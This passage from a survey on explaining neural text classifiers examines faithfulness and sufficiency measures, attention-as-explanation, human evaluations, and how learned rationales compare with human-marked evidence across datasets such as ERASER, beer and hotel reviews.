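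| | Ordinary classifier | Mask-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing the top five words | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Fall after removing five random words | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The ordinary classifier looks better in the first row, but more than half of its fall also occurs with random words. Subtracting the random result removes some of the effect of broken text, but it doesn't correct for classifiers that rely on different numbers of words.

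LIME and SampleShapley also run the classifier on incomplete texts, so they may describe it better if it behaves more predictably on such texts. This would be a real improvement in explainability, but ordinary word dropout might achieve it too. Comparing VMASK with a classifier trained with random word dropout at the same average rate would test this. If VMASK still scored higher, the benefit would come from learning *which* words to remove and not just from training on incomplete texts.

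### What sufficiency measures

A rationale can also get a good sufficiency score without being very informative. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.52 for both the full text and the rationale. Sufficiency is a perfect 0, but the rationale barely supports the label. If the probabilities are instead 0.97 for the full text and 0.85 for the rationale, sufficiency is 0.12, which is worse, even though this rationale is strong evidence on its own.

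Kamp and colleagues examined the measure with human rationales for six datasets covering arguments, film reviews, hate speech, relations between two sentences, grammatical phrases and names. They made 14 versions of the tasks by varying the topic splits, label types and ways of combining annotators' marks. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, three times on each version.

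Two experiments measured how learnable the rationales were. The first trained a model to identify the rationale words and compared its F1 score with that of always choosing the more common answer. The second trained attention weights towards the rationales and measured the change in F1 for the task labels. If low sufficiency scores indicate informative rationales, rationales with low scores should be easier to identify and more helpful in training.

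The results did not support this expectation. Across the six datasets, sufficiency had no correlation with how well models identified the rationale words. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and the benefit from attention training was −0.49. This was in the expected direction, but with only six datasets it was far from statistically significant (p = 0.33). For the other three models, this correlation was weak or absent.

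For individual texts, the relationship was sometimes reversed. The researchers compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the rationale alone did worst, to the tenth with the lowest scores. On the tasks where attention training had helped most, the trained BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring texts than on the low-scoring ones. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

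Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the words outside the rationale, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". A high score means the context adds support for the label, and a negative score means it interferes with the rationale. But part of the link between the score and correct predictions follows from arithmetic. With two classes, the score, which is the fall in the correct label's probability, can exceed 0.5 only if the full text gives that label a probability above 0.5, so the prediction must be correct. If the score is below −0.5, the prediction must be wrong. Predictions with extreme scores at either end would therefore differ in accuracy even if the rationales had no value for training.

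With attention training, BERT's average F1 rose in 6 of the 14 versions, Pythia's in 7, ModernBERT's in 8 and GPT-Neo's in 6. After checking how much results varied between runs, the researchers considered 83% of BERT's improvements consistent, 43% of Pythia's, 25% of ModernBERT's and none of GPT-Neo's. BERT's largest gain was on arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, compared with 0.81 on familiar topics before the training.

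People chose the rationales in this study, so the training results don't show how well a model would learn from its own selections. The criticism of sufficiency applies to rationales chosen by people or by models, because the formula is the same for both.

### Does another training run give the same explanation?

Neural networks start training from random values, called the initialisation, and a different initialisation can lead to a different model with almost the same predictions. If the important words also differ between the two models, a list of them from one training run is weak evidence about the task.

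Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the initial values of the layers added on top of a pretrained language model. They used four language models and four datasets: financial headlines, two sets of film reviews and short biographies. When both classifiers agreed on a text, the researchers compared the quarter of its words that an explanation method ranked highest for each classifier.

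overlap = words in both lists / words in either list

If two lists of ten words share eight words, their overlap is 8/12, or 67%. Two random lists, each containing a quarter of the words, would overlap by about 14%. The table shows average percentages over all 16 combinations of language model and dataset.

| Explanation method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and "untrained" classifier |
|---|---|---|
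| Gradients | 68 | 69 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Gradient explanations of two trained classifiers agreed no more with each other than those of a trained classifier and an "untrained" one. This is only limited evidence against gradients, because the "untrained" classifier had random values only in its added layers and kept the trained one's language model, which the gradients may mainly have reflected. SHAP distinguished trained from "untrained" classifiers much more clearly.

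Explanations of the untrained classifiers also passed a deletion test. Removing the top-ranked words changed the predicted label sooner than removing random words, even though the added layers had learned nothing about the task. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's score on such tests with an untrained model's. A good score shows that the ranking describes the model's behaviour, but the model need not have learned that behaviour from the task.

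Two training runs can produce different explanations without either being wrong. Zafar and colleagues point out that several words in a review may support the same label, so two models can rely on different ones. A penalty on the number of words may make this more common. If "brilliant" and "wonderful" are equally useful, a selector that can keep only one may keep either. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the model found the right features either, since the network of Ross and colleagues learned the corner rule every time.

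The faithfulness of explanations can also vary between runs. Madsen and colleagues trained each model five times. Gradient explanations of a RoBERTa model that classified medical records for anaemia had an average faithfulness score of 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 30%. Kamp and colleagues expected attention training to make predictions more consistent between runs, but it didn't do so reliably. Agreement between runs rose in 10 of 14 versions for BERT and 8 for Pythia, and fell in some others.

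A single list of VMASK scores doesn't show which words would be selected again if the model were retrained. One could test whether learned importance is stable by training each method and an ordinary classifier several times and comparing the words selected in each run.

### Are attention weights explanations?

Researchers often present attention weights as explanations because they are easy to display and need no extra calculation. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace objected to this for two main reasons, which Madsen and colleagues summarise. Attention weights agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words, and Jain and Wallace could replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones without changing its prediction.

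A small calculation shows how the second result can arise. Suppose the vectors for "brilliant" and "wonderful" both have the value 2 in the direction that indicates positive sentiment. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined value is

0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 2 = 2

Swapping the weights also gives 2. The prediction stays the same, but someone reading the weights would name a different word as the main reason.

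Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the model might never produce the hand-changed weights for any input, so the experiment shows little about its normal behaviour. When they trained a second model to give similar predictions with different attention, they could not change the weights much without affecting performance. Pruthi and colleagues reported the opposite in 2020. Madsen and colleagues don't consider either training experiment a test of faithfulness, because both changed the training objective, so neither examined the original model. They also reject the comparison with gradients, since gradients may be unfaithful too.

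Their own retraining test gives mixed results. The table shows scores for an LSTM with attention, in percent.

| Task | Attention | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| IMDB reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Relations between two sentences | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| Medical records, diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |

Attention did well on most of the tasks, but integrated gradients did much better on film-review sentences. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so researchers need to test each combination. They tested attention in the LSTM but not in RoBERTa, because a transformer has many attention heads in many layers and no single accepted way to turn their weights into one score per word.

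The dispute has therefore narrowed but not ended. The evidence supports neither the claim that attention always explains a prediction nor the claim that it never does. Results from ordinary models can't settle the question for methods that train attention towards targets, like those of Tang and Choi and their colleagues. This training alters the attention weights and may alter how much the prediction depends on them, so these models need to be tested separately.

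### Tests with people

An explanation can pass automatic tests and still be useless to its readers. Dembinsky and colleagues call evaluation with people the gold standard for whether explanations help, but not for whether they are faithful. They also cite evidence that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of success. Edin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kayser and colleagues in which incorrect explanations persuaded physicians to accept an incorrect diagnosis.

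In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could guess a select-then-predict model's label from its rationale. They trained versions of the model to select between 10% and 50% of a film review, and chose 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly. Online workers saw only the selected words, guessed the sentiment of the full review and rated their confidence. Other workers saw the same number of randomly chosen words. No one saw the same review twice. 110 people completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

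When people saw only 10% of the words, they guessed correctly 61% of the time from the model's rationales and 63% of the time from random words. Longer rationales were more useful. The table gives the F1 scores of people's guesses.

| Share of words shown | Negative, rationale | Negative, random | Positive, rationale | Positive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
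| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that readers need about 40% of a review, while earlier models usually selected 10% to 30%. At 10%, the two-point difference doesn't show that random words are better. The paper reports a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.02), but the test compared which labels people guessed, not how often they were right. The finding also comes from only one model and one kind of text.

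Short rationales may fail readers by leaving out context that the predictor can do without. A predictor trained on thousands of short selections can learn which label an isolated adjective usually indicates, but a person who hasn't seen those selections may need the surrounding words to tell whether the adjective is praise.

In a smaller study, *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, Yan, He and Gui (2022) asked three people with computer science degrees to rate explanations of 100 texts on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared VMASK with an attention model called HAN and with their own method, HINT, which groups sentences by topic.

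| Question | HAN | VMASK | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader predict the label from the explanation? | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.37 |
| Does the explanation fit the model's prediction? | 3.92 | 4.06 | 4.28 |
| Does it show the key information in the text? | 3.79 | 3.93 | 4.11 |

The raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yan and colleagues call the second criterion "faithfulness", but such ratings measure plausibility. The study also compared three different designs and did not include the same classifier without masks, so VMASK may have been rated higher than HAN because of the different network or the way the explanations looked.

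Neither study tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. Shen and colleagues used only correct predictions, and the ratings collected by Yan and colleagues don't measure how many errors people caught. A direct test would show one group explanations of an ordinary classifier and another group explanations of the same classifier trained with masks. Both groups would see the same proportion of correct and incorrect predictions, predict their model's output on new texts, and decide when to reject its answer.

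## Do the learned features match what people consider relevant?

Overlap F1, which compares the words a model selects with those that annotators marked as relevant, varies widely between tasks. The strongest system that Liu and colleagues tested scores 0.83 on comments about a beer's appearance but only 0.39 on comments about a hotel's cleanliness. The quality of the model explains only part of such gaps, because the score also depends on which words the annotators marked, how much they agreed, and how many words the researchers let the model select.

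### How people marked the texts

For the beer reviews, annotators labelled each sentence in 994 reviews with the aspects it covers, such as appearance or smell. Lei and colleagues treat the sentences about an aspect as the human rationale for its rating. But a sentence can be about an aspect without explaining its rating. In one review with a positive label for appearance, the human rationale is "pours a rather crisp yellow almost orange with a thin head", which contains no praise. A selector can therefore score well just by finding sentences on the right topic.

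The annotated beer reviews are also nearly all positive. Only 13 of Liu and colleagues' 936 test reviews for appearance are negative. A selector that picked sensible phrases from positive reviews but commas from negative ones would therefore score almost as well as one that picked sensible phrases from both.

Lei and colleagues measured only precision, the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. Their selector reached 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. An attention model that selected about as many words reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. High precision is easier to achieve than high F1, because a selector that picked a single word from the right sentence would have 100% precision.

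The hotel reviews have three test sets, for location, service and cleanliness. Each set has 200 reviews, about half of them negative. People marked 8.5% to 11.5% of the words as relevant. Liu and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed with each other on the beer or hotel reviews, so the models' scores can't be compared with a human score.

ERASER does provide such scores. DeYoung and colleagues combined seven existing datasets in which people had marked evidence for the labels. Some of the original annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the label, so a model could lose points for selecting other good evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for new marks covering all the evidence in some or all of the test texts for film reviews, BoolQ and Evidence Inference (questions about the results of medical trials). Only one doctor marked each medical article, so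 Evidence Inference has no agreement score.

| Dataset | Task | Human agreement (F1) | Texts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Check a claim against a text | 0.87 | 24 |
| Film reviews | Positive or negative | 0.80 | 96 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.80 | 9,807 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question correct? | 0.75 | 99 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense multiple choice | 0.65 | 100 |
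| BoolQ | Yes-or-no question | 0.62 | 199 |

These figures are not all comparable. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, the researchers marked some texts themselves and compared their markings with the existing rationales. For the other datasets, they compared each annotator with the majority, which includes that annotator's own vote.

The film reviews had only two annotators, so a majority probably means that both marked the word. The annotators' average recall of 0.99 and precision of 0.69 fit this. If both marked about the same number of words, comparing one directly with the other would give an F1 of about 0.69, not 0.80. A model that scored 0.69 on film reviews would then agree with one person about as well as a second person does.

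Instructions to annotators also shape the rationales. In e-SNLI, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence when the pair was neutral, meaning that neither sentence followed from nor contradicted the other. Any word that a model selects from the first sentence of such a pair therefore counts as an error, even if it affected the model's prediction.

### Overlap on beer and hotel reviews

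The table gives overlap F1 on the beer reviews for models that select about 20% of the words. The basic model is Lei and colleagues' selector–predictor design. FR, an earlier method, makes the selector and predictor share the network that reads the text, which discourages codes between them. A2I is Liu and colleagues' method of training with an attacker.

| Aspect | Random words | Basic model | FR | FR with A2I | Highest possible |
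|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.19 | 0.721 | 0.802 | 0.827 | 0.96 |
| Aroma | 0.18 | 0.498 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.88 |
| Palate | 0.15 | 0.588 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.77 |

The random and highest possible scores are not from the paper but follow approximately from the share of words selected, s, and the share that people marked, h:

random F1 = 2 · s · h / (s + h)

highest F1 = 2 · min(s, h) / (s + h)

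People marked 18.5% of the words for appearance, 15.6% for aroma and 12.4% for palate. A model that must select 20% of each review therefore has to include many unmarked words for palate, even if it finds every marked one. This explains only part of the difference in scores between appearance and palate, since FR with A2I reaches 86% of the highest possible score for appearance but only 70% for palate.

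On aroma, most of the improvement comes from FR, which raises the score by 0.196, while A2I adds 0.018. On palate, FR does worse than the basic model, and combining A2I with the basic model gives the highest score, 0.597.

The number of words a model selects can also change its score without changing how well it finds relevant text. When the basic model selects 10% of the words instead of 20%, its score for appearance falls from 0.721 to 0.488. Precision barely changes, from 69.8% to 69.3%, but recall falls from 74.6% to 37.6% because the model can select only half as many words.

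On aroma, by contrast, selecting more words lowers the basic model's precision, from 0.637 at 10% to 0.498 at 20%. Multiplying precision by the share selected shows that the shorter selections take about 8.1% of the full text from marked sentences, and the longer ones 9.0%. Nearly all the extra words therefore come from sentences that people did not mark for aroma. A model forced to select a fixed share of the words must do so whether or not it has found more evidence.

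All these text results come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that 12 combinations of dataset and length are enough to rule out chance. A2I raised the overlap in all 12, with both the basic model and FR, which is good evidence that it usually helps. But the size of each gain is uncertain, and a gain of 0.02 could easily change with another seed.

On hotel reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, the basic model scores 0.471 for location, 0.335 for service and 0.316 for cleanliness. FR with A2I scores 0.573, 0.477 and 0.394 on the same three aspects. The number of words selected explains little of these results, because the highest possible scores are all above 0.9. The basic model's scores come from the earlier FR paper, so part of the difference between the models may be due to how each group ran its experiments.

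### Why did agreement fall with BERT?

The basic model scores 0.488 for appearance with a GRU, a small recurrent network that reads words in order. With BERT, a stronger language model, it scores only 0.200. Liu and colleagues copied the BERT score from an earlier paper, so the two results differ in more than the network.

One difference is that the BERT experiments left out the continuity penalty. The human rationales are whole sentences, and without this penalty, training does less to encourage the selection of neighbouring words. The BERT model may also have selected too little text. Its precision was 48.7% and its recall 11.7%, which implies that it selected about 4% of the text if people marked 18.5%. Even if every word in a selection that short were correct, the score could not exceed 0.4. This estimate is rough, because the earlier paper may have averaged the scores differently.

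However, copying the figure can't explain everything. In the researchers' own experiments, FR fell from 0.508 with the GRU to 0.264 with BERT, and FR with A2I fell from 0.577 to 0.336. BERT can predict the label from the full text more easily, so its selector may be better at encoding the label for the predictor. The gain of 0.072 from adding A2I to FR with BERT is consistent with this, but the gain with the GRU was almost as large. No experiment changed only the network or only the penalty, so the cause is still unknown.

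### A language model as a comparison

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. When they prompted it with two example reviews and their human rationales, it scored only 0.157 for beer appearance, 0.206 for aroma and 0.164 for palate. In one example about appearance, it quoted praise for the balance of the taste and the words "overall, a good beer", which are good reasons to call the review positive but don't describe the beer's appearance.

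Training the model on the labels raised the three scores to 0.602, 0.598 and 0.504. On hotel reviews, the two examples alone gave scores of 0.516, 0.483 and 0.411, close to those of FR with A2I. Comparisons with models that select a fixed share of the words are approximate, because Llama could choose how many words to quote. Newer language models may do much better.

### Input mask optimisation

Researchers can also look for human-like rationales in an ordinary classifier that never learned to select words. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023) describes a method for this called MaRC ("mask-based rationale creation"). MaRC leaves the trained classifier unchanged and searches for the best mask for each text separately, so its scores are attributions.

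Like their self-training method, MaRC uses the mask to blend a text with filler tokens, which gives a kept text and its complement. The search minimises

−log p(class | kept text) + log p(class | complement) + α₁ · (average mask value)² − α₂ · average of log σ

The first two terms favour masks that keep all the evidence for the class and leave none in the complement. The squared term keeps the mask small, since an average mask value of 0.6 is penalized four times as much as one of 0.3. The last term rewards a wide spread, σ, for each word's score, so that the mask covers phrases, as in the self-training method.

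At each step, the method calculates how a small change in the mask would affect this total, then adjusts the mask. It also adds random noise to the altered texts, because an unconstrained search can find inputs that a network classifies with high confidence but that look meaningless to people. A search takes hundreds of runs of the classifier, or two to three minutes per review with BERT. The self-training method avoids this search by training a network to produce the mask directly.

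On the ERASER film reviews, MaRC had an overlap F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.436 for LIME and 0.428 for a SHAP-based method. Selecting every word would score about as well as MaRC. People marked an average of 31.4% of the words, so selecting all of them gives a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.48. Brinner and Zarrieß also used human rationales to set the number of words selected, by fitting a small model to the rationales of the other test reviews.

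Average precision is a better test because it depends on the ranking of the words and not on a chosen length. MaRC scored 0.469, the SHAP-based method 0.439 and LIME 0.380. A random ranking would score about 0.31. The order of the top two is uncertain, because MaRC scored 0.428 and the SHAP-based method 0.442 when Brinner and Zarrieß compared the methods on the same reviews in their self-training paper, using a very similar measure.

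Removing the complement term from the objective lowered overlap F1 from 0.473 to 0.396. Removing the reward for wide spreads lowered it only to 0.447, but a stricter score, which requires whole passages to match, fell from 0.163 to 0.091. Some of the agreement with people therefore comes from the researchers' assumption that people mark connected passages. The researchers also chose the settings by how coherent the explanations looked on other reviews.

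### Film reviews and biology abstracts

The self-training paper tests many methods on film reviews and on a harder task, which is to decide which of ten hypotheses a paper on invasion biology addresses. Invasion biology is the study of species that spread outside their native range. The dataset for this task contains 954 titles and abstracts, and people marked the evidence in 750 of them.

For the scores below, each method selects exactly as many tokens as the human annotators marked in that text. This makes precision, recall and F1 equal, and no method gains from choosing a better number of tokens.

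| Method | Film reviews | Biology abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.312 | 0.222 |
| LIME | 0.369 | 0.273 |
| SHAP-based sampling | 0.426 | 0.320 |
| MaRC | 0.423 | 0.351 |
| Basic selector and predictor | 0.508 | 0.270 |
| Self-training | 0.544 | 0.416 |
| Model trained on human rationales | 0.626 | 0.509 |

Among the methods that did not train on human rationales, self-training agreed with them most closely. On film reviews it scored 0.544, well below the agreement between two annotators, estimated above at about 0.69. Brinner and Zarrieß report no annotator agreement for the abstracts.

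The basic selector–predictor model did well on film reviews but barely better than chance on the abstracts. One likely reason is that it selects a single rationale for each text, while an abstract can address several hypotheses and people marked separate evidence for each. But this can't be the only reason, because CAR, which selects a rationale for each class, reached only 0.280.

On film reviews, self-training also matched whole passages better, scoring 0.195 on the stricter passage measure compared with 0.169 for the model trained on human rationales. That model had learned from the original film annotations, which cover only 7.2% of the words, but the test used the newer, longer ones. On the abstracts, training on human rationales did better, scoring 0.257 compared with 0.194 for self-training.

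Brinner and Zarrieß used human rationales to decide which version of the model to keep, although self-training doesn't use them to update the model. After each pass through the training data, they measured agreement with human rationales on separate validation texts and combined it with classification performance. Someone without human rationales couldn't choose a version this way and might get lower agreement.

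### Do more accurate models agree more with people?

A model that classifies better doesn't necessarily select more of the words people marked. On hotel location, the basic model classified 97.5% of reviews correctly and had an overlap of 0.471. FR was less accurate, at 93.5%, but had an overlap of 0.571. On film reviews, the basic selector–predictor model classified less well than an ordinary BERT classifier (0.930 against 0.965), but its rationales matched human ones better than any of the usual attributions for that classifier did.

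*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* tested whether the *same* model agrees more with people when its answer is right. It used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets. The prompts contained a few solved examples and asked the model to quote evidence and then give a label. Among the datasets, SciFact and HealthFC involve checking scientific and medical claims, and WikiAttack involves finding personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. The table shows GPT-4's overlap with the human rationales.

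| Dataset | F1, correct label | F1, wrong label | Precision, wrong label | Recall, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| SciFact | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| MultiRC | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| HealthFC | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Overlap was higher for correct labels on all five datasets, although the difference on HealthFC was not statistically significant. On MultiRC, the score of 0.71 for correct labels is close to the human agreement of 0.75 that DeYoung and colleagues measured.

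The very large differences on WikiAttack and SciFact may partly come from how the datasets are built. WikiAttack has human rationales only for comments that people labelled as attacks. If GPT-4 wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes a phrase from it, there is no human rationale for the phrase to match. Precision is then zero, but recall can count as perfect because there was nothing to find. The same can happen in SciFact when the text contains no evidence about the claim. This would explain why recall stayed so high for wrong labels while precision fell sharply.

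The results for Gemini are harder to use. On Evidence Inference, the paper reports an average F1 of 0.83 for correct labels, but a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.61. An average F1 cannot exceed the midpoint of average precision and average recall if all three cover the same texts, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or calculated on different texts.

The association is useful to someone checking a model's work, even if part of it comes from the labels, because an irrelevant quotation is a good reason to doubt the answer. But the study covers prompted language models from 2023 and 2024, so it does not show that selectors trained only on labels behave the same way.

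### Human attention in text and images

Older studies asked whether neural attention resembles human attention. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das et al., 2016) gave people a blurred picture and a question, and let them sharpen the parts they needed to answer it. The resulting maps agreed with each other much more than with the attention of the networks tested.

Sen and colleagues collected similar data for text in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020). People judged the sentiment of Yelp reviews and marked the words that influenced them. Among the recurrent networks compared, those that read the text in both directions had the most human-like attention. Those networks predate the transformers that now dominate language processing.

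*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compares the regions of photographs that dozens of image classifiers rely on with the regions that people found most useful for recognising an object. The more accurate classifiers of that time relied on regions less like the human ones. Training with maps of the human regions improved both agreement and accuracy. But this result is several years old, and it depends on attributions that may not describe every network equally well.

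Agreement with people on images can also depend on what the explanation is supposed to show. Brinner and Zarrieß applied MaRC to a vision transformer's classification of a photograph of an animal. The mask covered only the head and tail when it had to show what separated the correct class from all others, but more of the animal when it could include anything typical of the class. A person's outline of the animal would match the larger mask better, although both masks explain the same classifier. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not measure overlap with human marks on photographs.

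### Where agreement is high, and why

Agreement is highest when the evidence is a short passage on a recognisable topic. Comments about a beer's appearance are usually easy to separate from the rest of a review, and FR with A2I scores within 0.14 of the maximum. GPT-4 also scored highly on personal attacks when its label was correct. In film reviews, many passages can support the same judgement, and both models and people agree less on which to select. Agreement is lowest on hotel service and cleanliness, biology abstracts and medical claims.

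Comparison with a model trained on human rationales helps to show whether a low score comes from a difficult task or a poor method. Self-training closes 74% of the gap between random selection and that model on film reviews, and 68% on biology abstracts. These percentages are much closer than the raw scores of 0.544 and 0.416. The lower score on the abstracts is therefore mostly due to the task, since even the model trained on human rationales reproduces them poorly there. For the basic selector–predictor model, the percentages are 62% and 17%, so the method accounts for much of the difference between its results on the two datasets.

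Codes and other meaningless patterns explain some of the disagreement on reviews. A2I trains the predictor to ignore such patterns. It raised the basic model's overlap on hotel service by 0.136, its largest gain, but only to 0.471. Guests who praise the service may often praise the rooms too, and the model could then use either comment. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation for the hotel reviews.

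Another possible cause is that texts contain more evidence than people marked. To test this, the researchers in the few-shot study removed the human rationale from each text and asked the model for the label again. If the answer was still correct, they concluded that the text contained other usable evidence. The table shows how often GPT-4 still answered correctly, first for all texts and then for those where it had originally missed much of the human rationale.

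| Dataset | Correct without human rationale, all texts | Correct without human rationale, missed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 72% | 76% |
| HealthFC | 68% | 69% |
| MultiRC | 66% | 64% |
| SciFact | 63% | 52% |
| WikiAttack | 53% | 33% |

The paper concludes that models mostly miss human evidence when other good evidence is available. On Evidence Inference, HealthFC and MultiRC, GPT-4 was correct without the human rationale on most of the texts where the model had missed it. But GPT-4 did about as well without the rationale on texts in general, so other evidence does not seem especially common where the model disagreed with people. Some of GPT-4's correct answers on MultiRC must also be guesses, because there are only two possible labels, and it may know the answer to a medical question without reading the text. On WikiAttack, where the model missed the human evidence in only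 15 texts, other evidence was usually absent.

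## Should learned importance match human judgement?

A low overlap score counts against a model only if the model should select what people would select. Researchers who build select-then-predict models disagree about whether it should, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

### The hospital example

Dai and Goebel criticise the common belief that a good rationale agrees with human knowledge. In their hypothetical example, a model reads radiology reports and predicts cancer from the name of the hospital, because the training data are biased. People would care more about symptoms, so this rationale would have no overlap with theirs. Dai and Goebel still see nothing wrong with it. It accurately shows what the model learned from the data, and readers can see from it that the prediction may be unreliable. If a model highlighted the symptoms but still relied on the hospital,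 its overlap score would be higher, but readers would not see the problem.

They therefore prefer to measure a model's accuracy when it can use only a fixed share of the input. This requires no human annotation, and it doesn't penalise a model for finding patterns people don't know about.

However, their measure would not reveal the hospital problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 reports from a cancer centre, 90 of them positive, and 100 from a general hospital, 10 of them positive. A model that selects only the hospital's name is right 90% of the time. If a model that selects the symptoms is right 85% of the time, the hospital's name scores higher on their measure. The ranking would change only if the test included reports from other hospitals, where the name is useless. With the original data, only a reader who knows that a hospital's name is a bad reason to diagnose cancer would notice the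 problem.

### Accurate predictions from wrong selections

Liu and colleagues use overlap with human rationales as their measure instead of accuracy, because a predictor can learn to classify training texts even from random fragments. Their aim is also different. They want to explain the connection between a text and its label, whichever model makes the prediction. A model may base its prediction on a full stop, for example, but that doesn't explain why a reviewer liked the beer.

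One of their experiments supports this view without relying on human opinion. It used BA2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs (networks of connected points), each containing one of two small patterns that determine its class. A program inserted the patterns, so the correct selection is known. The basic selector–predictor model selected about 20% of each graph, close to the size of the pattern, and classified 95.2% of the graphs correctly. But its overlap F1 with the pattern was only 0.364, averaged over five training runs. Adding A2I raised the overlap to 0.400, a gain no larger than the variation between runs, and left the accuracy at 95.2%. With or without A2I, most of the selection lay outside the pattern, although the predictions were nearly always right.

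For real texts, human marks replace this answer key. In the hospital example, they would be the wrong standard for Liu and colleagues' aim, because if the hospital's name predicts the label in the dataset, it is part of the connection between text and label, but doctors would not mark it. Overlap with human marks can measure that connection only in data without such shortcuts, which is the only kind of data Liu and colleagues make claims about.

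Dai and Goebel accept that a selector and predictor can develop a hidden code, which accuracy would not reveal. They also consider user studies valuable before people rely on such models.

### People read a highlight as a reason

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, describes two ways people may understand highlighted text. They may take it as a summary, meaning that the model first shortened the text and then based its decision on the short version, or as evidence, meaning that the model decided first and then chose words that support the decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither process, because the selector may already have predicted a label when it chooses the words.

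The paper's example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a model whose selector was trained to imitate human rationales wrongly labels this review negative. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", but people avoid giving it as a reason. The selector can therefore base a negative label on "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. If "Hawaii" replaced "Iran", the prediction would become positive. The highlight matches what a person might mark, but it hides the cause of the error.

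Jacovi and Goldberg also tested how well a separate network could predict the decision from only the positions of the selected words in IMDB reviews. For a model of Lei and colleagues' design, the network was right 69.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. For example, a selector might keep more words in negative reviews.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject the view that explanations should look more like human ones. They argue that the user wants to understand the decision, while a plausible explanation serves a model's designer who wants to persuade the user. If the prediction is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes the mistake look like a deliberate lie. They instead require "aligned faithfulness", which means that the model must work the way a reader of the explanation would assume, though the highlighted words may look absurd.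 *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that this requirement applies only to interpretations, because evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it.

Their remedy is a different order of steps, called predict-select-verify:

1. A classifier predicts the label from the full text.
2. A selector picks words to support that label.
3. The classifier reads only those words, and the selection is valid if the label stays the same.

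The selector then cannot influence the decision that its highlight supports, and accuracy doesn't fall, because the classifier reads the whole text. But a highlight can pass the check without containing the cause of the decision. Suppose the classifier called the film review negative because of "Iran". The word "disappointed" would still pass the check if it also leads to "negative" on its own.

### What does the explanation explain?

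Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "rationale", for explanations of different things. The table applies this to the hospital example.

| What the reader wants explained | Correct rationale | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's decision | The hospital's name | Change the name and see whether the prediction changes |
| The pattern in the dataset | The hospital's name | Predict the label from the name with a model that did not train with the selector |
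| The medical task | The symptoms | Compare with doctors' marks, or test on reports from other hospitals |

Dai and Goebel want to know what the model learned from its training data, so the hospital's name is correct by their standard. Overlap with human rationales is a suitable measure only for the last row. Jacovi and Goldberg are concerned with the question in the first row, and with whether readers know that the highlight answers that question.

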